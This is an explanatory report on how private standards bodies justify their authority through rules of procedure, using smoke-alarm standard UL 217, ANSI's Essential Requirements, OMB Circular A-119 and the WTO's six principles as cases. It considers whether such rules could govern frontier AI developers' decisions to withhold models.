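# Procedural Legitimacy in Private Standards Bodies and Decisions to Withhold Frontier AI

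## Why private standards bodies need rules of procedure

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or describing something. Most standards come from standards bodies, which are usually private organizations. Governments write many standards into law, and courts, insurers and retailers also rely on them, so a private committee's text can bind people who had no part in writing it. Standards bodies defend that power by citing their rules of procedure, which settle who may take part, how a vote passes and what happens to objections. In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Whether rules of this kind could also govern decisions to keep an AI capability from the public has since become a practical question.

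### Who writes standards

The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which instructs US federal agencies on using private standards, defines a standard to include the "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics" for products and processes, as well as definitions, dimensions, test methods and labels. It excludes codes of ethics and rules of professional conduct.

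Hundreds of organizations, perhaps thousands, write such documents. *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (Coglianese, 2022) reports that ASTM International, one of the largest, has more than 12,000 standards in print, and that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are the national standards bodies of some 165 countries, has more than 23,000. In the United States, public officials sit on the committees much as other participants do. Elsewhere the state is more directly involved. South Korea's leading standards body, for example, is a government agency.

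The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), itself a private organization, accredits the procedures of more than 230 standards bodies. Jones (2026) explains in *Standards Spotlight* that people often take an "ANSI standard" to be ANSI's own work, when ANSI has only confirmed that another body followed an acceptable process in writing it.

### How a voluntary document becomes binding

In principle anyone may ignore a standard. The smoke alarm on a bedroom ceiling shows how little that can mean in practice.

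The American standard for smoke alarms is UL 217, named after the testing organization Underwriters Laboratories. *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements*, by Heizman and Michael, describes what an alarm must now do to pass. It must respond in time to both smoldering and flaming polyurethane foam, a common furniture filling. It must also stay silent through a measured amount of cooking smoke, because people tired of false alarms take the batteries out. UL 217 does not itself require anyone to make or buy such an alarm.

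Building and fire codes make private standards mandatory. Connecticut's state fire marshal, Volkert, wrote to local fire marshals in *General Information Notice 24-01 Unlisted Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* that the state fire safety code requires alarms to comply with UL 217 and their installation to follow NFPA 72. NFPA 72 is the alarm code of the National Fire Protection Association, another private body, and it refers back to UL 217. Lawyers call it incorporation by reference when the law adopts a document by naming it instead of copying out its text. According to the Penn Program on Regulation (2022), American federal and state agencies have made tens of thousands of private provisions mandatory this way.

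Whether a new edition of a private standard has legal force depends on which edition the law names. The Iowa Administrative Code (2025) requires residential alarms listed under edition 8 or 9 of UL 217, so a new edition has no force there until Iowa's officials act. Congress treated new editions in two different ways in one section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, which governs a housing program for people with AIDS. For carbon monoxide alarms, the section cites the 2018 International Fire Code, and later updates count only once the responsible cabinet secretary adopts them by public notice. For smoke alarms, it cites NFPA 72 "or any successor standard", which gave legal force to text that a private committee had yet to write. Since December 2024, NFPA 72 has also applied across federally assisted housing, including homes rented with Section 8 vouchers, as Idaho Housing tells its landlords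 and tenants.

A 1996 statute also requires U.S. federal agencies to use private consensus standards rather than their own in procurement and regulation, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must report its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget.

Courts can use a standard to judge whether a manufacturer took enough care. In January 1993, a fire in Davenport, Iowa, killed a three-year-old boy and severely burned his brother. Their parents sued BRK, the maker of the family's smoke alarm, arguing that the alarm had failed to sound promptly. Chief Justice McGiverin's opinion in *Mercer v. Pittway Corp* (2000) shows that much of the dispute concerned UL 217, a standard for smoke alarms. BRK's experts testified that the model met the standard, while the family's experts argued that the standard's test fires did not resemble real house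 fires. BRK had also relied on UL 217 when more than 360 customers complained that their alarms had not responded to smoke. It put the returned alarms through the standard's smoke box test, and none failed. If the family's experts were right about the test, that result was weak evidence that the alarms worked. The jury found for the family, but the Iowa Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly admitted many of the complaints and wrongly allowed punitive damages. The ruling therefore leaves open how far compliance with UL 217 should have protected the company.

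American courts and legislatures disagree about how much legal weight to give industry standards. Coglianese collects examples. Nevada's supreme court approved an instruction that jurors should presume negligence if an elevator violated an industry safety code and the violation caused the injury. A Kentucky statute presumes, until someone proves otherwise, that a product has no defect if it conformed to the standards of its day. Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld a judge's refusal to let jurors hear about a standard for electric hoists, because the case was not about negligence.

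Market pressure is the least reliable of these routes. Complying with UL 217 helps a manufacturer satisfy insurers and customers, and Amazon says it requires every fire alarm in its store to comply. But a retailer's rule is effective only to the extent that the retailer checks compliance. *The Hidden Danger in Many Smoke Detectors (and How to Avoid It)* (Kantra, 2025) reports that the product-review site Wirecutter found that five of Amazon's ten best-selling smoke alarms in September 2025 had no recognized safety certification.

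### Unelected authors with something to sell

The people who write the smoke alarm standard UL 217 are not accountable to voters, and some of them work for companies that sell smoke alarms. Heizman, a vice president of the alarm maker Kidde, and Michael list manufacturers on the technical committee alongside fire safety experts, code officials, testing organizations and consumers. The Iowa court's account of who created the standard included fire departments, scientists and government agencies, but not manufacturers.

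The Iowa case illustrates what a manufacturer can gain or lose from a standard. BRK's best-selling alarm used ionization, which responds well to flaming fires and less well to smoldering ones. It cost $6 to $10, and about 100 million were in the market. A photoelectric alarm, which is better at detecting smoldering fires, cost about $20, and an alarm combining both methods cost about $30. A committee could have pushed the cheaper alarm off the market by making the smoldering test harder, or protected it by leaving the test alone. A family buying an alarm cannot find out whether anyone improperly influenced the test, though these facts are not evidence that anyone did.

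Keeping manufacturers off the committee would be a poor remedy, since they know the most about how alarms work and what a new test would cost. Coglianese counts industry expertise and speed among the advantages of private standards and names capture as the corresponding danger, meaning that businesses may take over the power to regulate and use it for themselves. Access to the text is also contentious, because standards bodies hold copyright in their documents even after a legislature has made them law, and many charge for copies.

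Standards bodies justify their decisions by appealing to procedural legitimacy, the claim that a decision deserves acceptance because of how it was made, whatever its content. On this view, a company that lost the vote on a new smoke test still has reason to accept the result if it had a fair chance to argue against the test. The claim does not cover the quality of the test, since a committee can follow every rule and still choose a bad one.

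### The five requirements

Five requirements recur in American law and policy on standards: openness, balance, consensus, due process and appeals. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) traces how they developed. The first federal circular on standards, issued in 1980, listed procedural requirements, which the government dropped two years later as burdensome and costly. In 1998 it made the five attributes part of the definition of a consensus standards body, but explained only consensus. It added fuller definitions in 2016. ANSI has a more detailed code, and the World Trade Organization has a separate set of principles for international standards.

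Openness means that anyone with an interest in the subject can take part on equal terms and see how the work is done. It guards against a closed group of companies writing a rule that their competitors and customers learn about only once it is finished. An open process can still be expensive to join, so the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider whether fees or ways of participating keep out small companies, public interest groups and the general public.

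Balance is a spread of members across interest categories, such as producers, users and the general public, so that no category can decide alone. It is meant to prevent dominance, where one interest is so strong that other views get no fair hearing. The crudest way to achieve dominance is committee packing, which means recruiting members or voters to win a particular vote. A body that neglects balance may also lose legal protection. A 2004 statute protects bodies with the five attributes from the strictest form of antitrust liability, under which a court condemns conduct without weighing its actual effects. In a 2018 lawsuit that Contreras discusses, NSS Labs, which tests cybersecurity products, sued the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization and several of its members, alleging that they had colluded on standards that disadvantaged some testing companies. The defendants invoked the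 statute. The US Department of Justice urged the court not to dismiss the claim on that basis, because by NSS's account the organization consisted mainly of security companies, with only a few testers, and so might lack the balance the statute requires.

People disagree about whether balance needs its own rule. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical protocols, has no such rule. In a 2012 letter, it told the government that openness and due process already largely provided balance. Contreras, who has served as its lawyer and was one of the letter's three signatories, considers its process effective and widely admired. But openness helps only those who take part, and some standards bodies have found it hard to persuade consumer groups to spend the time. Quotas have a weakness too, because a balanced committee may be voting on a text whose main choices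 industry has already made. When the law professor Robert Hamilton studied ASTM in the 1970s, its voting committees met their quotas, but the members of the smaller groups that did much of the detailed drafting came largely from industry.

Consensus is substantial agreement, not necessarily unanimity, reached after the committee has considered objections. Requiring it stops a bare majority from pushing a draft through over serious objections, without letting a single holdout block everyone else. At ASTM, for example, a member who votes against a draft must give technical reasons in writing, and the committee must then either change the draft or find the objection unpersuasive. The draft must win a vote at each level, from task group to subcommittee to main committee.

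Due process is the right to state a position, to have it considered and to appeal. In practice it consists of published procedures, notice of meetings, enough time to read a draft, access to other participants' objections to it and an impartial way of settling disputes. Without these, a chair could call a vote before opponents had read the text, or receive an objection and never answer it.

Appeals help enforce the other four requirements, because without them a committee that broke its own rules would also judge whether it had done so. The federal definition requires only that procedural appeals, which challenge how a decision was made, be handled impartially. A member who received proper notice and a fair hearing has no ground for a procedural appeal, even if they think a smoke test is technically mistaken.

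### How withholding decisions differ

A withholding decision is a decision not to release a model, capability or finding, or to release it only to selected users. For example, an AI developer might find that its new model can locate unknown security flaws in hospital software, and give access only to the companies able to repair them. That choice would affect hospitals, rival developers and independent researchers. None of them elected the developer, and it may profit from deciding who gets access, so the question of legitimacy is much the same as with smoke alarms.

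A decision to withhold a model differs from a standard in three ways. First, it concerns one case, while a standard is meant for repeated use. UL 217 applies to every alarm that a manufacturer submits, and it has had ten editions, so a committee that gets a test wrong can correct it in the next one. Second, a withholding decision is often urgent, while standards can take years to develop. The smoke research behind the recent editions of UL 217 began in 2006, as a follow-up to a 2004 federal study. Third, a withholding decision may rest on facts that nobody can safely publish. Anyone can read how an alarm performed in burning foam, but a full account of the hospital flaws would give attackers the information that the developer was trying to keep from them.

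In standards work, a withholding decision is probably most similar to a laboratory's decision about whether a particular alarm passes. The Office of Management and Budget calls this conformity assessment and defines it separately from the writing of standards, to which the five requirements apply. A general rule about when developers should withhold a capability could be a standard in the ordinary sense, but a decision applying that rule to a particular model could not.

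Most of the cases in the following sections concern standards. A safeguard that worked there because outsiders could inspect the evidence, or because a committee could take another year, may fail for a decision to withhold frontier AI if that decision allows neither.

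## The ANSI Essential Requirements

The *ANSI Essential Requirements* is the most detailed American version of the five requirements. A standards body must follow this code to call its work an American National Standard. ANSI published the current edition in January 2025 (ANSI, 2025) and confirmed in a February 2026 notice to standards bodies that that edition remains in effect unchanged (ANSI, 2026).

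### What ANSI does

ANSI accredits the procedures of standards bodies and checks, for each standard, whether the bodies followed them. According to ANSI's training slides, *American National Standards (ANS) Process* (2025), there are more than 14,000 American National Standards. ANSI also coordinates work among standards bodies. In November 2026, it was asking for views on a possible effort to coordinate standards for updating encryption quickly and safely (*Preparing for Quantum*, 2026).

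To become accredited, a standards body must be a legal entity and submit its procedures, which ANSI opens to public comment before deciding. The applicant also describes its field of work, but only "for informational purposes". By accrediting a body, ANSI therefore approves its way of making decisions, not its technical skill. ANSI's rules also apply only to the standards that a body chooses to submit as American National Standards. The body may publish other standards under looser rules, so a buyer who knows only that a standard came from an accredited body cannot tell how the body agreed on it.

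Three committees of ANSI members run the system. The Executive Standards Council maintains the code, accredits standards bodies and supervises audits. The Board of Standards Review approves individual standards, and the Appeals Board hears final appeals. ANSI's members include standards bodies and trade associations, so this oversight is closer to peer review than to outside regulation, although conflict-of-interest rules apply to the committees.

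Even a federal agency follows the *Essential Requirements* when it develops American National Standards. *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), which governs the information technology laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names the *Essential Requirements* as the final authority on all questions of procedure. The laboratory uses a canvass, in which a list of interested parties votes in place of a standing committee.

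### From first notice to final approval

Suppose a standards body wants to add a new smoke test to its standard for alarms. It first sends ANSI a notice that explains why the project is needed, identifies the groups likely to be affected and lists the interest categories it expects on the consensus body, the committee that will vote. ANSI publishes the notice in its weekly bulletin, *Standards Action*, and a 30-day comment period follows. If someone with a direct and material interest asks for more information or a discussion during that period, the standards body must reply in writing within 30 days of the comment deadline. ANSI also expects standards bodies to know who their stakeholders are and to reach them through websites, direct mail, conferences or other suitable channels, because the bulletin alone does not satisfy the duty to give notice.

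A rival organization may object that the proposed test duplicates or conflicts with an American National Standard of its own. ANSI considers two standards to be in conflict if following one would prevent a manufacturer from properly following the other. If the objection arrives in writing within the 30 days, the two sides must organize a deliberation among the affected groups within 90 days of the comment deadline. The draft cannot go to public review until the deliberation is over, unless the standards body can show that it tried in good faith to arrange one. The participants may decide to write a joint standard, or one side may narrow or drop its project. They may also leave the disagreement unresolved, because the outcome is not binding unless the standards body accepts binding terms. The Board of Standards Review later receives a report of the deliberation, and it may not approve a standard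 that duplicates an existing one unless there is a compelling need.

Public review of the draft lasts at least 30 days for a short revision that fits in the bulletin, 45 days if people can obtain the draft electronically within a day of asking, and 60 days otherwise. A disputed project can take 195 days to reach the end of a 45-day review: 30 for the first comments, 90 to hold the deliberation, 30 to report on it and 45 for the review, although a separate annex allows provisional standards in some urgent cases. If the standards body makes a substantive change after the review, it must publish the change for another round of comments. ANSI gives the example of changing "should" to "shall", which turns a recommendation into a requirement.

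The standards body must try to resolve every relevant objection, whether it came from the public or from a committee member who voted no. It has to tell each objector in writing what it decided and why, and tell those who remain unsatisfied that they can appeal. For public comments, ANSI suggests that the reply can set a deadline and warn that the standards body will consider the objection resolved if it hears nothing more. Since the right to appeal depends on the objection remaining unresolved, a member of the public who overlooks the reply can lose that right. ANSI does not allow this for committee members, whose negative votes stand until they change them.

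Members may vote while public review is still under way, so the first count is not necessarily final. The standards body must send the whole committee every unresolved objection, its attempt to resolve each one, and any substantive change to the draft. Members can then respond, confirm their votes or change them. If a member does not reply, the original vote stands. ANSI calls this step recirculation. It is probably the most valuable safeguard in the code, because every voting member sees an outsider's objection even if the standards body's staff find it unpersuasive.

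After any appeals at the standards body have ended, the body submits the draft to ANSI with evidence of each step. If no objections remain unresolved, ANSI can approve the draft administratively. Otherwise, the Board of Standards Review considers whether the standards body followed its procedures, reached consensus and made an effort to resolve the objections.

The board mainly reviews procedure, but it must also refuse a standard that is "contrary to the public interest", contains unfair provisions or is unsuitable for national use. The code does not define these terms. Other rules limit what a majority can write into a standard for its own commercial benefit. A smoke alarm standard could require independent testing for safety reasons, but could not require a particular laboratory or a brand-name component. It could rely on a patented invention only if the patent holder promised to license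 it without unfair discrimination, either free or on reasonable terms.

### How six votes out of fifteen can be enough

The substantial agreement in ANSI's definition of consensus means more than a simple majority. Each standards body sets its own numerical test, subject to ANSI's approval. The code offers one example, with two conditions:

- A majority of the consensus body must return ballots, counting abstentions.
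- At least two-thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions.

A draft can pass a 15-member safety committee with the support of six members, or 40 percent. Suppose twelve members return ballots, of which six approve the draft, three reject it and three abstain. This meets the first condition, which requires eight ballots. Excluding the abstentions leaves nine votes, and the six approvals are exactly two-thirds of them.

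Abstentions count toward the required turnout but are left out of the approval rate, so a member who has doubts but abstains to stay out of the argument makes approval easier than one who votes no. If the three members who abstained had voted no, the draft would have had six votes in favor out of twelve and failed.

A standards body may also leave unexplained negative votes out of the count if the ballot clearly tells members that they must explain a negative vote. Suppose that one of the six supporters changes sides, so that the vote is five to four and the draft fails with 56 percent. If two of the four opponents gave no reasons and the body excludes their votes, the count becomes five to two, or 71 percent, and the draft passes. The body does not have to recirculate those two votes or tell the members who cast them about their right to appeal. The rule makes sense because a committee cannot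 resolve an objection that nobody has stated, but members who do not know the rule could lose a vote because of it.

A vote that meets the numerical test demonstrates consensus only "in part", so an opponent could still ask the Board of Standards Review whether 6 members out of 15 amount to substantial agreement. The definition of consensus does not specify whether to measure agreement among all members or only among those who voted. A standards body could avoid the argument by adopting a stricter rule, such as approval by a majority of all members.

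### Balance and the choice of categories

ANSI words its balance requirement less strictly than most of its other requirements. It says the process "should have a balance of interests" but "shall not" be dominated. It describes the numerical limits as past practice. "Historically", no interest category has had more than one-third of the seats on a consensus body for safety-related standards, or a majority on a body for other standards. A standards body may ask the Executive Standards Council to approve a different formula. If it has no approved alternative and its committee falls short, it must try to recruit members from the missing groups, but it doesn't have to succeed.

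ANSI does not accept a general call for members, or outreach limited to the standards body's own members, as a remedy for an unbalanced committee. The Board of Standards Review routinely asks for evidence that the standards body approached the underrepresented category by name. ANSI recommends pausing the project while recruitment continues but does not require it.

ANSI and five other organizations started a fund in 2022 to help consumers with the cost of taking part. In 2023, consumers made up less than 2 percent of participants in ISO's technical committees, according to ISO records cited in ANSI's slides. Those committees are international, and American ones may differ, but the figure suggests that consumers often do not take part even when invited. The rules on openness remove some obstacles. A standards body may not make people join an organization before they can vote, impose undue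 financial barriers, or set unreasonable technical qualifications. It may still charge a participation fee if it can defend the amount on appeal.

On a safety committee of 15, the one-third limit gives each category at most five seats. Approval requires two-thirds of the vote, or ten votes if everyone votes, so five manufacturers acting together can neither pass nor block a draft without help. For a standard that is not safety-related, a single category could hold seven seats. At full turnout, those seven members could not pass a draft on their own, but they could block one, because only eight votes would remain. People may dispute which limit applies, since ANSI does not define "safety-related", though it assumes that a standard is safety-related if the word "safety" appears in its title or scope.

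The limits apply to seats, not votes cast, so one category can still decide the result when turnout is low. If only eight members of the safety committee return ballots, for example, five manufacturers might approve the draft while two fire officials reject it and one researcher abstains. The turnout is just sufficient, and five votes out of seven is more than two-thirds. The draft therefore passes the numerical test with approval from manufacturers alone, even though the committee satisfies the balance limit. The fire officials' reasons would still go to all 15 members in recirculation, but the result would stand unless someone responded.

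Whether a committee is balanced also depends on how the standards body defines the categories. ANSI tells standards bodies to consider at least producers, users and a general interest category, and allows many others, including consumers, retailers, insurers, regulators and testing laboratories. The table shows one hypothetical committee of 15 under two sets of definitions.

| Members | One producer category | Makers and suppliers separate |
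|---|---|---|
| 5 from alarm manufacturers | Producer | Manufacturer |
| 3 from makers of alarm components | Producer | Supplier |
| 4 from fire departments | User | User |
| 3 university researchers | General interest | General interest |
| Largest category | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Within the one-third limit? | No | Yes |

If all producers are in one category, industry holds a majority and the committee fails even the looser limit for standards unrelated to safety. The same committee meets the stricter limit for safety standards if component makers are counted separately. Either classification could be reasonable, because a sensor company may sell to many industries and have little stake in which alarm design is adopted, or it may depend on one alarm manufacturer for most of its sales.

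The code forbids creating categories "for the purpose of avoiding balance requirements", and each category must be clearly distinct from the others. But purpose is difficult to prove if a standards body can give a plausible reason for the split. The rules about individual members are easier to apply. A standards body usually classifies consultants by the interests of whoever pays for their participation, so an independent engineer whom an alarm manufacturer pays to attend meetings would normally count as a producer. Members must disclose outside funding that might change their classification. The general interest category is only for people who fit nowhere else, which makes it harder to place industry allies there. ANSI also advises standards bodies to obtain a member's written agreement before changing that member's category, to avoid suspicion of manipulating the balance.

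The code also allows what Hamilton found at ASTM, where people from industry did much of the drafting for balanced committees. ANSI's requirements for the consensus body apply to working groups only if the standards body's own procedures extend them, and the committee can start from an existing draft.

### Dominance and the need for a complaint

A balanced committee can still have a dominant member. Under ANSI's definition, dominance can come from "superior leverage, strength, or representation", so counting seats may not reveal it. For example, one manufacturer might employ the only engineers who can run the smoke test, or buy so much from the other companies on the committee that they hesitate to oppose it.

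The prohibition on dominance covers the whole standards development process, but a standards body doesn't have to test for dominance unless a directly and materially interested party alleges it in writing. A practical argument for this is that influence is harder to measure than membership, and a body that had to prove the absence of dominance in every project would spend much of its time on committees where nobody saw a problem. Participants are also well placed to notice signs of dominance, such as a chair who keeps cutting them off.

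Relying on complaints to detect dominance is a weakness because the people best able to complain may have reasons not to. A supplier could lose a customer by accusing it of dominance. Consumers who never joined the committee may not know anything happened, and a member who has come to rely on one company's data may not see that as a problem. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a process was free of dominance.

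Once a complaint arrives, the standards body has to review it promptly, without waiting for the project to end. ANSI recommends that anyone involved who has a conflict of interest step aside. The code contains no specific test, but ANSI suggests looking for participants who deliberately prevent others from speaking, submit comments designed to force repeated votes, or try to control the agenda, the timing of ballots or the membership of the committee. These signs fit aggressive conduct in meetings better than economic pressure outside them. American courts have also dealt with abuse of standards procedures, most famously in Hydrolevel and Allied Tube.

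### Appeals about procedure

Someone who believes that a standards body broke its rules first appeals to that body. The body must handle the appeal impartially, address the concerns fully and issue a prompt written decision. Any fee must be reasonable and fixed in advance, with a way to request a waiver. ANSI normally hears the case only after the body's own appeals process has finished, but a challenge to the body's continuing accreditation does not have to wait. Within ANSI, appeals against the approval of a standard go to the Board of Standards Review, and those about accreditation go to the Executive Standards Council. The Appeals Board is the final level of appeal.

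The code guarantees only procedural appeals, though a standards body may choose to hear others. The line between procedure and substance is not entirely sharp, because ANSI counts "whether a technical issue was afforded due process" as a procedural question. A fire researcher could not win an appeal by showing that the new smoke test poorly imitated a house fire, but might win by showing that the committee had received evidence of this and never considered it. The usual remedy would presumably be for the committee to consider the evidence, and it could still vote for the same test afterward.

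Appellants must also prove that the action or omission has harmed them or will harm them. This is easy for a manufacturer whose product would fail the new test, but much harder for a family that might one day buy a less effective alarm, even though the family could lose more. The requirement keeps out frivolous appeals and people with no stake, but it favors those with identifiable commercial losses.

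The right to appeal covers inaction as well as action, and appeals of inaction have no deadline. This matters because a standards body can have a large effect by not acting. It may abandon a proposed American National Standard, or withdraw its approval of an existing one, at its own discretion and without a vote of the consensus body. A committee could spend two years on a new smoke test and have no say in whether the project is dropped. The code requires consensus to adopt a standard but not to abandon one, and a decision to withhold an AI model is more like abandoning a standard.

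### Audits and withdrawal

After accreditation, ANSI's oversight depends heavily on records that standards bodies keep themselves. Each body must keep evidence that it followed both the code and its own procedures, and it returns a form each year confirming that its procedures comply. ANSI warned that bodies that missed the March 9 deadline for the 2026 form might put their accreditation at risk. ANSI also audits standards bodies periodically, and can order a special audit if an appeal or a submission raises concerns. Auditors can check whether a body answered its objectors and recirculated their comments, but they are less likely to detect private pressure that was never recorded.

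If a body no longer meets the conditions for accreditation, the Executive Standards Council can ask it to correct the problem. If the body does not, the council gives at least 30 days' notice and then withdraws the accreditation, along with the approval of every affected standard. Withdrawal would also harm manufacturers and regulators who rely on those standards, which may make the penalty difficult to use.

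ANSI can grant Audited Designator status to a standards body with an extraordinary record. The body may then approve its own American National Standards without going to the Board of Standards Review. In return, it accepts additional audits under an agreement of at most two years, and it must cover ANSI's legal costs if someone sues over a standard it approved this way. This saves time but removes the outside check on unresolved objections before a standard takes effect.

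ANSI can also withdraw an approved standard for cause. Anyone with a direct and material interest may request this at any time if the standard has harmed or will harm them. The grounds include a breach of the patent policy, unfair provisions, conflict with the public interest and failure to make a good-faith effort to resolve conflicts. A due process violation also counts, but only if the Executive Standards Council has already found it through an audit or appeal. The standards body has 30 days to answer the request, and the requester then has 30 days to decide whether to continue. The Board of Standards Review may withdraw the standard, keep it or order further checks, and either side can appeal to the Appeals Board.

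Standards bodies normally have to revise or reaffirm an American National Standard within five years, even if nobody challenges it, and its approval expires after ten years if they have done neither. There is an exception for mature technologies, but not for health or safety standards.

### Why federal agencies use these standards

Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, requires federal agencies to use standards developed by private "voluntary consensus standards bodies". It also requires them to take part in these bodies' work when that serves the public interest and fits the agencies' missions and budgets. The Department of Energy's summary of the Act describes the government as changing from a developer of its own standards to a customer for standards developed by others. According to the Office of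 Management and Budget, the goals include saving the cost of writing government standards, drawing on private expertise and reducing the burden on companies of meeting separate public and private requirements.

*Circular A-119* has a broad exception for cases where using a consensus standard would be impractical, which covers standards that are inadequate, inefficient, inconsistent with the agency's mission, or less useful than another standard. An agency that thinks a private smoke test is too weak therefore does not have to adopt it, even if the committee followed its procedures carefully. If no consensus standard would be effective, the Circular directs agencies to consider other widely used standards, including ones developed outside the consensus process, before writing their own. The system is still in operation, and the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities*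 (2026) provides templates for the department's annual reports.

Section 12(d) does not define a voluntary consensus standards body, so agencies use the Circular's definition, which consists of the five requirements. That definition does not mention ANSI, so a standards body can qualify without accreditation. ANSI's code is much more specific on most points. The Circular has no numerical limits on interest categories, no sample voting rule and no fixed comment periods. It defines consensus as "general agreement", while ANSI requires substantial agreement by more than a simple majority. The two are closer on patents. Under both, holders of essential patents are expected to license them without discrimination, either free or for a reasonable royalty.

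The government deliberately left room for interpretation in the Circular's section on balance. The Office of Management and Budget's 2014 draft used the phrase "balance of representation", and several commenters questioned the change from "balance of interest", the wording of the previous Circular and of ANSI's code. The office replied that it had meant to be consistent with both, and shortened the term to "balance" to avoid confusion and give standards bodies flexibility in how they determine it. Other commenters argued that the aim was to keep a single interest from controlling decisions, and the office agreed. The final text, like ANSI's rule on balance, uses the word "should": a broad range of parties should be meaningfully involved, and no single interest should dominate.

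The office softened other parts of the draft after standards bodies and others complained about the burden. It dropped a requirement that people be able to participate "at all stages" and changed "full access" to other participants' views and objections to "access". It said the access rule was meant to ensure an adequate record for resolving objections and appeals.

Procedure is one of many things agencies are supposed to consider when they choose a standard. Under the Circular, they should weigh how far the standards body displayed the five attributes alongside the level of protection the standard provides, its costs and benefits, and whether the agency could enforce it. The Circular also recommends that agencies scrutinize standards that involve less objective judgments more closely than those that mainly define terms or methods of measurement. For example, a standard for measuring smoke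 density would ordinarily need less examination than one that sets how much smoke must trigger an alarm.

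## The World Trade Organization's six principles for international standards

The *Essential Requirements* determine which documents may be called American National Standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members are governments, has faced a similar question about which standards count as international. One of its treaties requires governments to base regulations on international standards but does not name the bodies that write them. In 2000, a WTO committee adopted six principles for how those bodies should work.

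### Why a trade treaty deals with procedure

A company that sells smoke alarms in twenty countries would prefer to make one model. If each country has its own test, the company may have to redesign the alarm and pay to retest it for every market. A government could also choose a test that domestic alarms pass and foreign ones do not. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, is meant to reduce such barriers while leaving governments free to regulate.

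*International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (2013), by WTO staff members Wijkström and McDaniels, explains how the agreement leads governments to use international standards. Article 2.4 requires them to base their technical regulations, which are mandatory product requirements, on "relevant international standards". They may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, for instance because of the country's climate. Article 2.5 gives them a further reason to comply. If a regulation serves an aim such as safety and follows a relevant international standard, WTO members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

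The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not name the bodies whose standards count as international, whereas a parallel WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three. Governments can therefore choose, and they often disagree. Wijkström and McDaniels counted 364 concerns that governments had raised about one another's measures in the agreement's committee by late 2012. International standards came up in 129 of them, and the discussions referred to more than forty bodies. Such disputes remain common. The committee discussed 79 trade concerns at its 100th meeting, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

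Many of these arguments are about procedure. The United States rejected the International Olive Council's olive oil grades, saying they reflected only the views of the council's European and Mediterranean members. It also defended packaging rules for lithium batteries stricter than those of the International Civil Aviation Organization, partly by arguing that the organization had decided by vote instead of by consensus.

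### What the principles ask of a standards body

The Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, on which every WTO member sits, adopted the six principles by consensus. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström reprint them in *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?* (2018). The principles are addressed to standards bodies and consist almost entirely of things a body "should" do.

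Transparency means that interested parties in every WTO member country can easily find out what a body is working on. The body should announce a proposed standard early, describe its scope and purpose while changes are still possible, and supply the draft to its members on request. It should then allow adequate time for written comments, take them into account and publish the finished standard promptly. The committee did not specify how many days are adequate.

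Under the openness principle, a standards body should admit the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members without discrimination. It should let them take part at every stage, from the proposal of new work to the final vote and later reviews, so inviting outsiders to comment on a nearly finished draft would not be enough.

Under the principle of impartiality and consensus, the process should not favor the interests of particular suppliers, countries or regions. The body's procedures should consider the views of everyone concerned and try to reconcile conflicting arguments. Impartiality also applies to practical matters such as the price of documents and the right to turn an international standard into a national one.

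The principle of effectiveness and relevance deals mostly with the content of standards. They should meet regulatory and market needs, keep up with science, and avoid distorting competition or holding back innovation. They should not favor one region's characteristics when other regions have different needs. Where possible, they should specify performance rather than design. For example, a smoke alarm standard would set how quickly an alarm must respond and let the manufacturer choose the type of sensor.

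Coherence asks international bodies to cooperate so that they do not duplicate or contradict one another's work.

Under the development dimension, bodies should look for tangible ways to help developing countries take part, such as technical assistance, and ensure that a formally open process does not exclude them in practice. Participation is still very unequal. According to the World Bank's *International standards proliferate, reshaping global economy* (2025), developing countries on average sit on less than a third of ISO's technical committees. Slides for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) give 2024 figures for national standards bodies, including their work at the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical products.

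| Income group of country | ISO and IEC committees joined | Delegates sent to ISO committee meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 9 |
| Lower-middle | 41 | 14 |
| Upper-middle | 125 | 65 |
| High | 228 | 525 |

Bodies from high-income countries joined about 11 times as many committees as bodies from low-income countries, but sent 58 times as many delegates. Membership counts therefore overstate how much poorer countries take part, although some of these countries may have little reason to join committees on products they neither make nor regulate.

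### The separate code for national bodies

Annex 3 of the treaty also contains a Code of Good Practice, mainly for bodies that write national, local or regional standards. *Key ICT Policy Principles*, from the trade group USITO, reproduces the text, which allows any standards body in a member's territory, governmental or not, to accept the code. Governments must ensure that their central government bodies accept it. For private bodies, they need only take the reasonable measures available to them, as the online guide *The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT)* explains.

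A body that accepts the code in Annex 3 agrees to base its standards on international ones, take part in international work and avoid duplication. It must allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft, except when a problem is urgent. In return, WTO members must acknowledge that a body that complies with the code meets the treaty's principles. A private American standards body could accept the code and follow it closely, but this would not make its standards international.

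### How the principles differ from ANSI's rules

The six principles and ANSI's code have a lot in common, including public notice, written comments and an effort to reconcile objections. But the principles are much less specific, with no voting threshold and no limit like ANSI's on the share of seats one interest category may hold. They also address a different kind of imbalance. ANSI's categories separate producers from users and the general public, while the WTO committee was mainly worried about favoritism toward countries, regions and suppliers. A committee with delegates from 100 countries, nearly all of them employees of manufacturers, would fail ANSI's test of balance but might reasonably claim to meet the WTO's principles.

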